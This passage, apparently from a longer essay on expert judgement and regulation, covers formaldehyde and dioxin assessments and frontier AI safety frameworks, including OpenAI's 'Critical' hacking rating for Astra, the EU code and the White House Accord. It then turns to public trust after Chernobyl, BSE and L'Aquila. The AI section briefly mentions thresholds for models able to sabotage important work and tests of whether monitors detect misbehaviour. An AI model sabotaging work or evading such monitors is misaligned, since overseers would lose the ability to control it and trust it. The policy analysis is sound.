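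The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the organisations that write many American standards, tries to prevent any one group from dominating. As a general rule, no single interest should have more than a third of the members of a committee on safety. Putnam and Graham mention an effort to tighten the institute's formaldehyde limit for chipboard flooring from 0.3 to 0.2 parts per million. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was working with industry on a similar voluntary standard, which did not require a formal new risk assessment. This approach avoided the argument about rats, but it gave people in homes with this flooring no estimate of the remaining risk.

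Industry still influences expert panels when it has no vote. Boullier and Henry found in *Toxic Ignorance* that data from industry "both flood, and guide" the daily work of expert panels on chemicals, and that the cost of protecting workers can affect what the panels discuss. Companies pay for much of this research because governments often can't afford to. But their money does not always determine the result, as the institute that produced the reassuring DNA measurements had also discovered the cancers in rats.

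In 1980 EPA and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study exhaust fumes. Both sides funded it, and review panels were meant to protect its researchers from the influence of either. In 1989 the institute published a study of carbon monoxide, a subject on which EPA's earlier research had run into trouble, and neither side turned it into a political dispute.

### The same evidence in different countries

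For many years the EPA assumed that dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant, carried some cancer risk at any dose. Regulators in Canada and Europe had much the same studies but assumed that low doses were harmless. The EPA began to reconsider only after scientists at an international meeting concluded that dioxin must attach to a particular receptor in a cell before it can do damage.

Neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more cautious. Jasanoff (2002) points out in *Citizens At Risk* that European countries were slower than the United States to control lead in the air and CFCs, but later went further in cutting sulphur pollution. Americans worried about traces of chemicals in food but accepted genetically modified crops, which many Europeans refused to eat. Weinberg noticed a similar contrast between American and Soviet reactors. American reactors had containment buildings, but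 Soviet pressurised-water reactors had none until shortly before he wrote, because Soviet engineers thought an accident serious enough to need one was not credible.

Jasanoff argues that countries have different ways of deciding which experts to believe. Americans tell pollsters that they have fairly high confidence in scientists, yet somebody challenges almost every major technical decision, usually in court. She suggests that Americans may trust science as a basis for policy partly because they can dispute any particular use of it. American agencies therefore disclose a great deal and try to present their science as separate from politics. In Britain, she argues, professionals were more secretive and people deferred more to experts.

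This explanation fits dioxin fairly well, but other causes are also likely. Governments may protect their farmers or manufacturers, and British consumers had just lived through the "mad cow" crisis when they rejected genetically modified food. American agencies, which shared a national culture but had different laws and leaders, also disagreed about formaldehyde. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned foam insulation that contained it, and a court overturned the ban the next year because the commission had relied too heavily on a single rat study. OSHA, which regulates workplaces, used the same study only in 1987, after a court had ordered it to consider a new rule.

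Jasanoff also argues that no country can claim its approach is the only rational one. The argument is convincing when the disagreement is about values, such as how much to spend to avoid a small risk. It is less convincing for dioxin, because low doses either cause cancer or they don't. Each country may have had good reasons for its assumption, but at least one was wrong.

### Does a blurred line help people who attack science?

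Many scientists worry that describing the line between science and policy as blurred gives interested parties an excuse to reject any finding they dislike. Weinberg quotes a journalist who asked in 1971, "If all questions are political, why not leave them all to the politicians?" EPA's history supports the worry. The agency had seven principles for identifying carcinogens in 1972 and seventeen by 1975, and by 1985 a White House office had listed thirty-one for the whole government. Each stated assumption gave opponents something to challenge. In a 1991 review, the White House budget office said there was "no accepted scientific basis" for assuming that results in animals apply to people. Most scientists thought the assumption reasonable, but because it was partly a policy choice, the office could dismiss it as unscientific. Jasanoff cites climate change, where conservative Republicans dismissed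 scientists' predictions as a political ploy by Al Gore.

She replies that claiming to rely on pure science did not protect EPA either. The agency lost credibility when critics found policy choices that it had presented as technical ones. She still wants to distinguish science from policy, and thinks scientists should keep a role separate from that of officials. She is also wary of openly political expert committees, because their approval would mean less. Her position is closer to the National Research Council's than the dispute suggests. Lemos and Kirchhoff write in *Boundary Organizations* that any such arrangement has to keep politics from distorting science and keep science from taking over political decisions.

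Scientific claims vary in how much they depend on policy choices, from very little for "Formaldehyde causes cancer in rats" to a lot for "the risk at 0.1 parts per million is 1 in 6,000." Calling both claims political without explaining this difference gives the public no way to tell a strong finding from a weak one.

The risks of formaldehyde are in dispute again. EPA published a final evaluation of them in January 2025, and in December it proposed changing the calculations. Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* reports that the agency wants to drop the cancer figures produced by its own scientific programme and base its limits on irritation of the eyes and nose. Citing its advisory committees, EPA says that preventing irritation will also protect people from cancer. EPA's *Revised Draft Unreasonable Risk Determination for Formaldehyde* (2025)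 still finds an unreasonable risk, including a risk of cancer from long-term exposure.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, welcomed the change as a step towards "the best available science". California's health-hazard agency, OEHHA (2026), said the revision was "not based on new science" and objected that EPA had dropped the straight-line cancer estimate and an allowance for differences between people. The California Attorney General complained that the draft would almost double the level EPA considers safe to breathe for a short time.

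Both sides claim to be defending science, as they did in the 1980s. But because EPA had to publish its assumptions, California could identify which ones the agency had changed and argue about each. If EPA had published only a new limit, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell whether the evidence had changed or only the policy. Agencies could make changes to their assumptions harder to abuse by saying beforehand what evidence would justify them. EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines partly did this by allowing the agency to depart from its usual method if it had substantial evidence about how a chemical causes cancer, but they left the agency to judge when the evidence was good enough.

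## Who is setting safety standards for advanced AI, and on what basis?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the EPA, and the first detailed safety rules for it came from the companies that build the models. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and most of its large American competitors have since written similar documents, called frontier safety frameworks. Governments and standards committees have begun to add rules. Several of these mainly require a company to publish a framework and follow it, and let the company decide how strict to make it.

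### What the companies' rules say

A company's framework lists a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each one, it sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards the company will use when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Its other thresholds cover models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19, models with enough skill and access to sabotage important work, and models that could automate the work of large research teams.

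The threshold for automated research is the most exact. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the speed of AI progress. If computing power and better methods together normally improve AI training ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time. An outsider with the right data could check this, but the figure measures the speed of research, not the chance of harm.

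*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The companies' frameworks were more practical in some ways. Microsoft, for example, first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and does a fuller assessment only if it finds them. Some frameworks also had procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly cover.

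The companies differed in what happened when a model reached a threshold. Meta tied its thresholds to a choice between stopping development, withholding the model and releasing it, while Anthropic tied each of its thresholds to a set of safeguards. Microsoft gave the decision to its executive officers, and Anthropic gave it to a "Responsible Scaling Officer" together with the chief executive.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

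OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that in early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the Critical level for hacking. It paused work and slowed the model down. This was a sensible use of the threshold, because tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out.

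On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold for a Critical rating, which it had never given a model before and which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests dated 3 September, covers attempts to trick the model, how well it obeyed restrictions, and how well monitors could detect misbehaviour. Two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, carried out some of the tests. The model is now in public use, and in December the institute said that its own hacking tests supported the Critical rating.

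OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and made the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on such decisions, but OpenAI's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recommends removing this power.

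That recommendation has a drawback. Releasing a model is partly a decision about values, and the National Research Council's 1983 scheme left such decisions to managers rather than assessors, so by its reasoning a technical advisory group should not have the last word on a release. However, managers at a government agency answer to Congress and the courts, while OpenAI's leaders answer to a board, and delaying a model costs the company money. It might be better to let leaders overrule the group only if they publish their reasons or get the consent of someone outside the company.

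The Astra case is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, because OpenAI slowed its model and gave it an alarming label. It is harder to judge whether the release was safe enough. The label describes what Astra can do without safeguards, so the decision to release it depended on how much danger the safeguards would remove. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify how likely such harm must be for the company to withhold a model.

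### A capability is not a risk

Ziosi and colleagues found much the same gap in the other frameworks. The companies rarely referred to the likelihood of harm in their thresholds and seldom explained why they had chosen them. Anthropic was among the most open, saying that it had loosely modelled its earlier safety levels on American rules for handling dangerous microbes. The comparison explains where the idea of levels came from, but not why a particular level of skill should trigger a particular safeguard.

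Two models that are equally good at hacking reach the same capability threshold, even if one company offers its model only to a hundred security firms it has checked and the other lets anyone download its model. The second model is probably much more dangerous. Thresholds for different capabilities are also hard to compare. A company may call one model's hacking and another's knowledge of biology "critical" without having asked whether they are equally likely to kill people.

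Capability thresholds are practical because companies can test a capability today. Drink-driving laws similarly limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, which police can measure, to reduce the chance of a crash. Crash records show how quickly that chance rises with alcohol, so a legislature can set a limit with some idea of the risk it is accepting. Nobody has comparable records that connect a model's score on a hacking test with the harm it will do.

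Choosing which dangers to cover is also a policy decision. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. These criteria keep the list short enough for a company to work on, but they also exclude any danger that nobody can measure yet, as they would have excluded CFCs in 1970.

Frameworks usually consider each danger separately. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely say how they would add the dangers together. A model could be just under the threshold for five dangers and still be riskier overall than one that slightly exceeds a single threshold. Farmer's original limit for reactors had the same flaw.

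Some companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as the world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. It makes sense not to count information against a model if every library already has it. But risk can build up if the baseline moves with each release. If each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model the company started with, although no single step looked large. Aviation regulators also compare new aircraft with old ones, but the old ones have flown for decades and have a known accident rate.

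### What governments require

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers a wider range of causes of risk than most company frameworks, including a model's tendencies, the tools it can use and the setting in which people use it. A company has to estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and explain in a report why it is going ahead with a release. If the risk is still unacceptable after the company has added safeguards, it must add more, halt the release or withdraw the model.

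The code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 80 of 100 test problems. The company might set its threshold at 60, because the testers may have missed some of the model's ability, users may find ways to improve it, and safeguards may fail. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that companies' frameworks often have no such margin.

But under the code, each company defines its own levels of risk and can express its estimates in several ways. It may give ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, or it may only call a risk "moderate". The first kind of estimate would be much easier for a regulator to challenge.

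Three American states have passed laws for large developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours for reporting. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Every company it covers takes in more than that in an average day, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

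Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no probability. A company has to say how it will deal with such risks, and can decide for itself how far to reduce them.

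The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with the companies. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order in June asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government has also used older powers. The Future of Life Institute's report says that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security under an export-control directive. Such powers let a government act quickly, but a company can't design a model to meet a limit that nobody has published.

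On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary.

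The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Announce what technical safety controls it plans, and when |
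| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

No deadline says when the auditors must finish their work.

### Slow committees and fast companies

Standards committees could in principle supply the common rules that the frameworks lack. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard on managing AI risk. An organisation following it decides how to measure consequences and likelihood, and how to account for several risks at once. But the standard was written with narrower AI systems in mind, whose purpose is known in advance. A company can describe the intended use of a program that reads X-rays much more easily than that of a chatbot. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act,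 mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring.

Standards committees also work slowly compared with AI developers. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A committee that took three years to agree on a threshold for hacking ability might publish it after every leading model had exceeded it. Committees can partly avoid this by standardising the method, for example how to justify a threshold and who must review it, and leaving the exact test to documents that are easier to change.

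An American project may try something like this. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published in June, invites companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for identifying and managing the risks specific to frontier AI. The committee writing it is part of INCITS, an information technology standards body that ANSI accredits.

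The announcement quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers. The same person was due to chair a public session on the subject in July. As on other standards committees, industry brings knowledge that the work needs, but it also has more money and time than most other members. ANSI usually limits any one interest to a third of the seats, but that would help only if the others could afford to attend.

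### Has anyone said how much risk is acceptable?

No company, law or committee described here has published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for a frontier AI model. Regulators, rather than manufacturers or operators, set numerical limits for American jetliners and British nuclear plants.

Several researchers want AI to have similar numbers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also recommend that companies replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. (One of the seven reviewers directs the Oxford institute behind both papers by Ziosi and colleagues, so these sources are not fully independent of one another.)

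For example, a government could borrow Britain's limit for major industrial sites and require that a model have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing an accident or attack that kills 50 or more people. Nobody could confirm from experience that a model met this limit, because by the 3/n rule that would take about 15,000 years of use without such an event, or 300 years with 50 models in use.

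The number could still be useful for choosing a capability threshold. Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed roughly this in a 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggesting that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds and then make most decisions by the latter. Suppose experts think there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a violent group will get past a model's safeguards and try to use it for an attack on this scale. To meet the limit, the group's chance of success must be no more than 1 in 50:

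1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000 per year

Testers could then look for the level of ability at which a group's chance of success rises above 1 in 50. If the experts thought an attempt was ten times more likely, the chance of success would have to be below 1 in 500, so the company would need a stricter threshold or better safeguards.

The figures for attempts would be very uncertain, and a company under pressure could choose convenient ones. But if the calculation were published, critics could say which figure looked wrong. Most frameworks give them no figures to dispute. More importantly, a legislature could choose the 1 in 5,000, since that choice requires no knowledge of computing, and leave the rest of the calculation to experts. At present a company makes both decisions when it writes a capability threshold, and the result looks purely technical.

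### Why the companies want flexible rules

Companies say that nobody knows enough yet to write fixed rules. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will work. This is plausible, given how quickly tests have become too easy for new models. A fixed rule might force a company to keep running an obsolete test instead of a better one.

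Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first scaling policies, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that another aim of the companies' rules was to make developers work urgently on safety. A general law might not serve that purpose. If a company has said that training a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain safeguards, its engineers have a strong reason to build those safeguards in time.

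Anthropic relaxed this kind of commitment in February 2026. In its earlier policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become more dangerous.

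A careful company could lower the total risk by working on advanced AI if its safety research reduces competitors' risk by more than its own work adds. Suppose one careful company has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and four competitors have a 1 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.1 per cent a year. If the careful company stops work and the competitors' chances stay the same, the total falls to 3.9 per cent. But if losing its safety research raises each competitor's chance to 1.1 per cent, the total rises to 4.3 per cent.

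So the argument can be right, but it depends on a small change in other companies' behaviour that nobody has measured. A company that would lose customers by pausing is not well placed to estimate that change. Each of the five companies might also think it is the careful one, in which case none would ever pause. Anthropic seems to accept part of this objection, because it says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

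The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI now support the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose their own weights and set demanding standards, so the companies' ranking is probably more informative than their letter grades.

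Researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, took a milder view of the February rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they welcome the reports on overall risk that Anthropic now has to publish, but note that these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it will not keep.

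Anthropic's log of changes gives some idea of how a company treats rules it can rewrite. In 2024 the company found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025, eight days before it first put one of its security standards into effect, it narrowed the range of dishonest insiders that the standard had to guard against. Both changes may have been reasonable, and outsiders can discuss them because Anthropic published them. But Anthropic could make them itself, whereas a regulator would not normally let a factory double its inspection interval after missing a deadline by three days.

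### Rituals and auditors

A company can follow its framework exactly and still learn little about its risks. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues draw lessons for AI from disasters in other industries. They warn that documents and audits can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Staff then complete the forms, but nobody uses the results to change a decision.

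One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department tested what would happen if interest rates rose, and correctly found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable. The bank then changed some assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and collapsed after a run by its depositors. A company that finds its model above a capability threshold could make a similar mistake by revising the threshold.

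Kroll and colleagues picked their cases after the disasters had happened. Many banks must have changed their assumptions for good reasons and survived, but the paper does not count them. It therefore shows how a risk exercise can fail, but not how often. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss worries about AI catastrophes as speculative, which makes the paper awkward to cite for people who want stricter frameworks to prevent one. The paper's point about rituals does not depend on that view.

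The paper also describes a kind of self-regulation that seems to work. Large internet companies employ engineers to keep services running, and agree beforehand how much failure to tolerate. If a service may be unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has reached that limit, the engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can often overrule them, but this is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

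This resembles a safety framework with a clear threshold, an agreed response and a penalty for overriding it. It works largely because a company loses money when its service fails. A company has less reason to spend money preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure such as regulation has to make the commitment binding.

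Independent auditors are one form of outside pressure. They have less to gain from a release than the company does, and they can see evidence that it has good reasons to keep from the public, such as details of how to defeat its safeguards. They may also notice if a threshold changed just before a model would have reached it. Kroll and colleagues mention studies which found that assigning someone to play devil's advocate in a team had little effect when the others knew it was only a procedure. An auditor who cannot see the evidence or cannot influence the decision could have just as little effect.

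A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one who causes little trouble. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review, though a regulator would be more independent.

Auditors also need a standard to check against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write. An AI auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards it described, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the remaining risk is too high. Under the White House Accord, the companies will write their own minimum standards for their safety controls, and those standards are due a month after the companies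 have to hire their auditors.

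## How should experts explain their judgements to people who are not experts?

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report urging scientists to improve the public's understanding of their work. Many scientists and officials worried that people rejected expert advice about risk because they could not understand the science. On this view, which critics call the deficit model, people will support expert advice if experts explain the science better.

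The model has some basis. Many people get basic facts wrong in surveys, and someone who believes that all radioactivity is man-made is likely to misjudge the risk from a reactor. But such errors may explain only a little of what people think about nuclear power.

### Does knowledge bring support?

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys tested people with true-or-false statements, such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked what they thought of science or a particular technology. After allowing for age, sex and education, the correlation between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Roughly speaking, someone who knew more science than 84 per cent of the population would be more favourable than about 53 per cent of it.

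The link was stronger, at 0.14, between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole. For genetically modified food it was close to zero, though it rose to about 0.07 when the quiz was about biology and genetics. For environmental science it was slightly negative, perhaps because one survey question was whether science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", which a well-informed person may reasonably doubt.

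Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more were more favourable to science everywhere except Morocco, and the average strength of the link was 0.16. The test of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions asked only whether people had heard of a vaccine. Earlier studies of controversial subjects also found groups, such as conservatives or religious people, among whom the link disappeared or reversed.

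The link between knowing about science and liking it is too weak to build a policy on, although defenders of the deficit model can fairly say that a link found in 143 countries is real. Surveys also can't show whether learning about science makes people like it or whether people who like science learn more about it. Even if the whole link came from learning, a country would have to teach its citizens a great deal to change their opinions slightly.

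### A three-week ban

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on Wynne's interviews with hill farmers there after the Chernobyl reactor accident. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British hills, but scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. Then on 20 June the government suddenly banned farmers in several areas, including Cumbria, from moving or slaughtering their sheep.

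Scientists expected the radioactivity in the lambs to fall below the legal limit within three weeks. Hill farmers sell few lambs before late August, so they could tolerate a short ban. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

The forecast relied on studies of alkaline clay soils. Caesium sticks to clay, so plants can't take it up, and lambs eat only the caesium that fell directly on the grass. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Plants took it up through their roots, and sheep ate it again. Researchers had studied how peat erodes, but not how caesium behaves in it chemically, and they needed about two more years to understand the mistake. The government didn't lift the last British restrictions until 2012.

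Officials also gave advice that hill farmers knew was impractical. They told farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said the extra sheep would have turned it into "a desert in days". Some farmers who waited as advised lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Another official expected radioactivity to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed, such as straw, but a farmer replied that he had never heard of a sheep that would look at straw.

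Researchers also tried spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the hillsides. They fenced sheep into separate plots to compare different amounts. The farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Farmers could watch some of the science themselves. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the man with the counter tested them again. The farmer said that it "makes you wonder". The man may have had good reason to retest them, since sheep jump about and spoil the reading. But retesting only the sheep that failed cannot catch any that passed by mistake.

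### Why the farmers talked about 1957

Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a huge nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast, and not from Chernobyl. The area still under restrictions was a crescent of hills near the complex. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium over largely the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret.

Scientists had a good answer, based on two radioactive forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while material from Sellafield typically had about ten times as much. The scientists said the samples from the hills showed the Chernobyl pattern.

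When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many began talking about the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought they were avoiding the question, but later realised that the farmers, who could not check the claim, were judging it by the record of the institutions making it. The farmers had also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures for other places or later dates, which suggested to the farmers that it either was hiding the data or had never collected any.

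Scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl, and the rest to sources such as nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who thought some of the contamination was there before Chernobyl were therefore right, although Sellafield was not the only source, as some had believed.

Some farmers believed that the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last. Others thought the scientists were too arrogant to see how little they knew. These theories contradict each other, as Wynne points out, but either would be a reason for distrust. Farmers rarely said such things in public, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one said. An official who took their earlier silence for agreement would have been wrong.

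Wynne's explanation is that the scientists threatened the farmers' social identity as specialists with their own skills. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, was sceptical about how much this adds. A simpler account explains much of what happened: scientists made a confident forecast, it failed, they didn't admit the error, and the farmers lost money. Wynne doesn't count how many farmers held each view, so it is hard to choose between the explanations. Under either one, a clearer lecture about caesium would not have solved the problem.

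### "Beef is safe"

The scientists in Cumbria did not realise how uncertain their forecast was. British officials knew they could not be sure that BSE, or "mad cow disease", was harmless to people, but they played down the doubt. The disease spread in the 1980s through cattle feed that contained animal protein. Officials thought it would probably behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that does not seem to infect people. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time the official inquiry reported in 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying.

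The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) cleared the government of lying. Officials believed that the risk to people was remote, but they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude" (quoted in The Independent), so they kept telling people that beef was safe. Its safety depended on precautions, such as keeping the brains and spinal cords of cattle out of food, and the inquiry found that some of the statements didn't mention them. People took this to mean that BSE could not infect them. Lord Phillips, the judge who led the inquiry, described "a campaign of reassurance, if not of sedation" in a lecture printed in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2001).

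When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and stopped believing what the government said about other risks. The reassurance probably also made beef less safe, because officials had not told the people who enforced the precautions that there might be a danger to human life. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a spinal cord is harmless has little reason to remove all of it.

Officials also found it hard to act on "we don't know". In late 1987 farmers could still send visibly sick cattle to slaughter for food. The agriculture ministry did not know whether this was safe, so it asked the Department of Health, which did not know either and set up a working party. The working party first met on 21 June 1988 and immediately advised destroying the carcasses. Phillips thought the ministry's own uncertainty should have been enough reason to act, and that the decision came at least six months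 late.

### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician was alarming people with his own predictions of a large one. On 31 March several members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government, met in the city. The seismologists thought a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule it out. But before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had said in a television interview that the small tremors were a good sign because they released energy, an idea that seismologists reject. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

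Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead told the court that their families used to go outside after a tremor, but had stayed indoors that night because experts had reassured them.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judge agreed, but held that the seven had assessed the danger superficially and given false reassurance. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It blamed De Bernardinis for the reassurance and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

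"Unlikely" was accurate, but people in L'Aquila also needed to know how the risk compared with usual. Suppose that the chance of a large earthquake is 1 in 100,000 in an ordinary week, and that a series of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. An expert could truthfully say that a large earthquake is unlikely, or that it is 100 times more likely than usual. Someone in an old stone house might go back to bed after hearing the first statement and sleep in the car after hearing the second. But if experts gave only the second, 999 out of 1,000 such warnings would be false alarms on these figures, though experts who fear prosecution may issue them anyway.

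### What happens when experts admit uncertainty

Many experts keep quiet about uncertainty because they expect to lose the public's trust if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation in five British experiments with a total of 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A second added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31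 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two averages could easily be due to chance.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their 10,519 participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10 to 34 per cent, and others saw a vague sentence like the British one.

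The table compares the pooled results of the first four British experiments with those from the 12 countries. It gives the difference in answers between readers who saw each kind of uncertainty and readers who saw none. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| Readers' rating | Range, Britain | Vague sentence, Britain | Range, 12 countries | Vague sentence, 12 countries |
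|---|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
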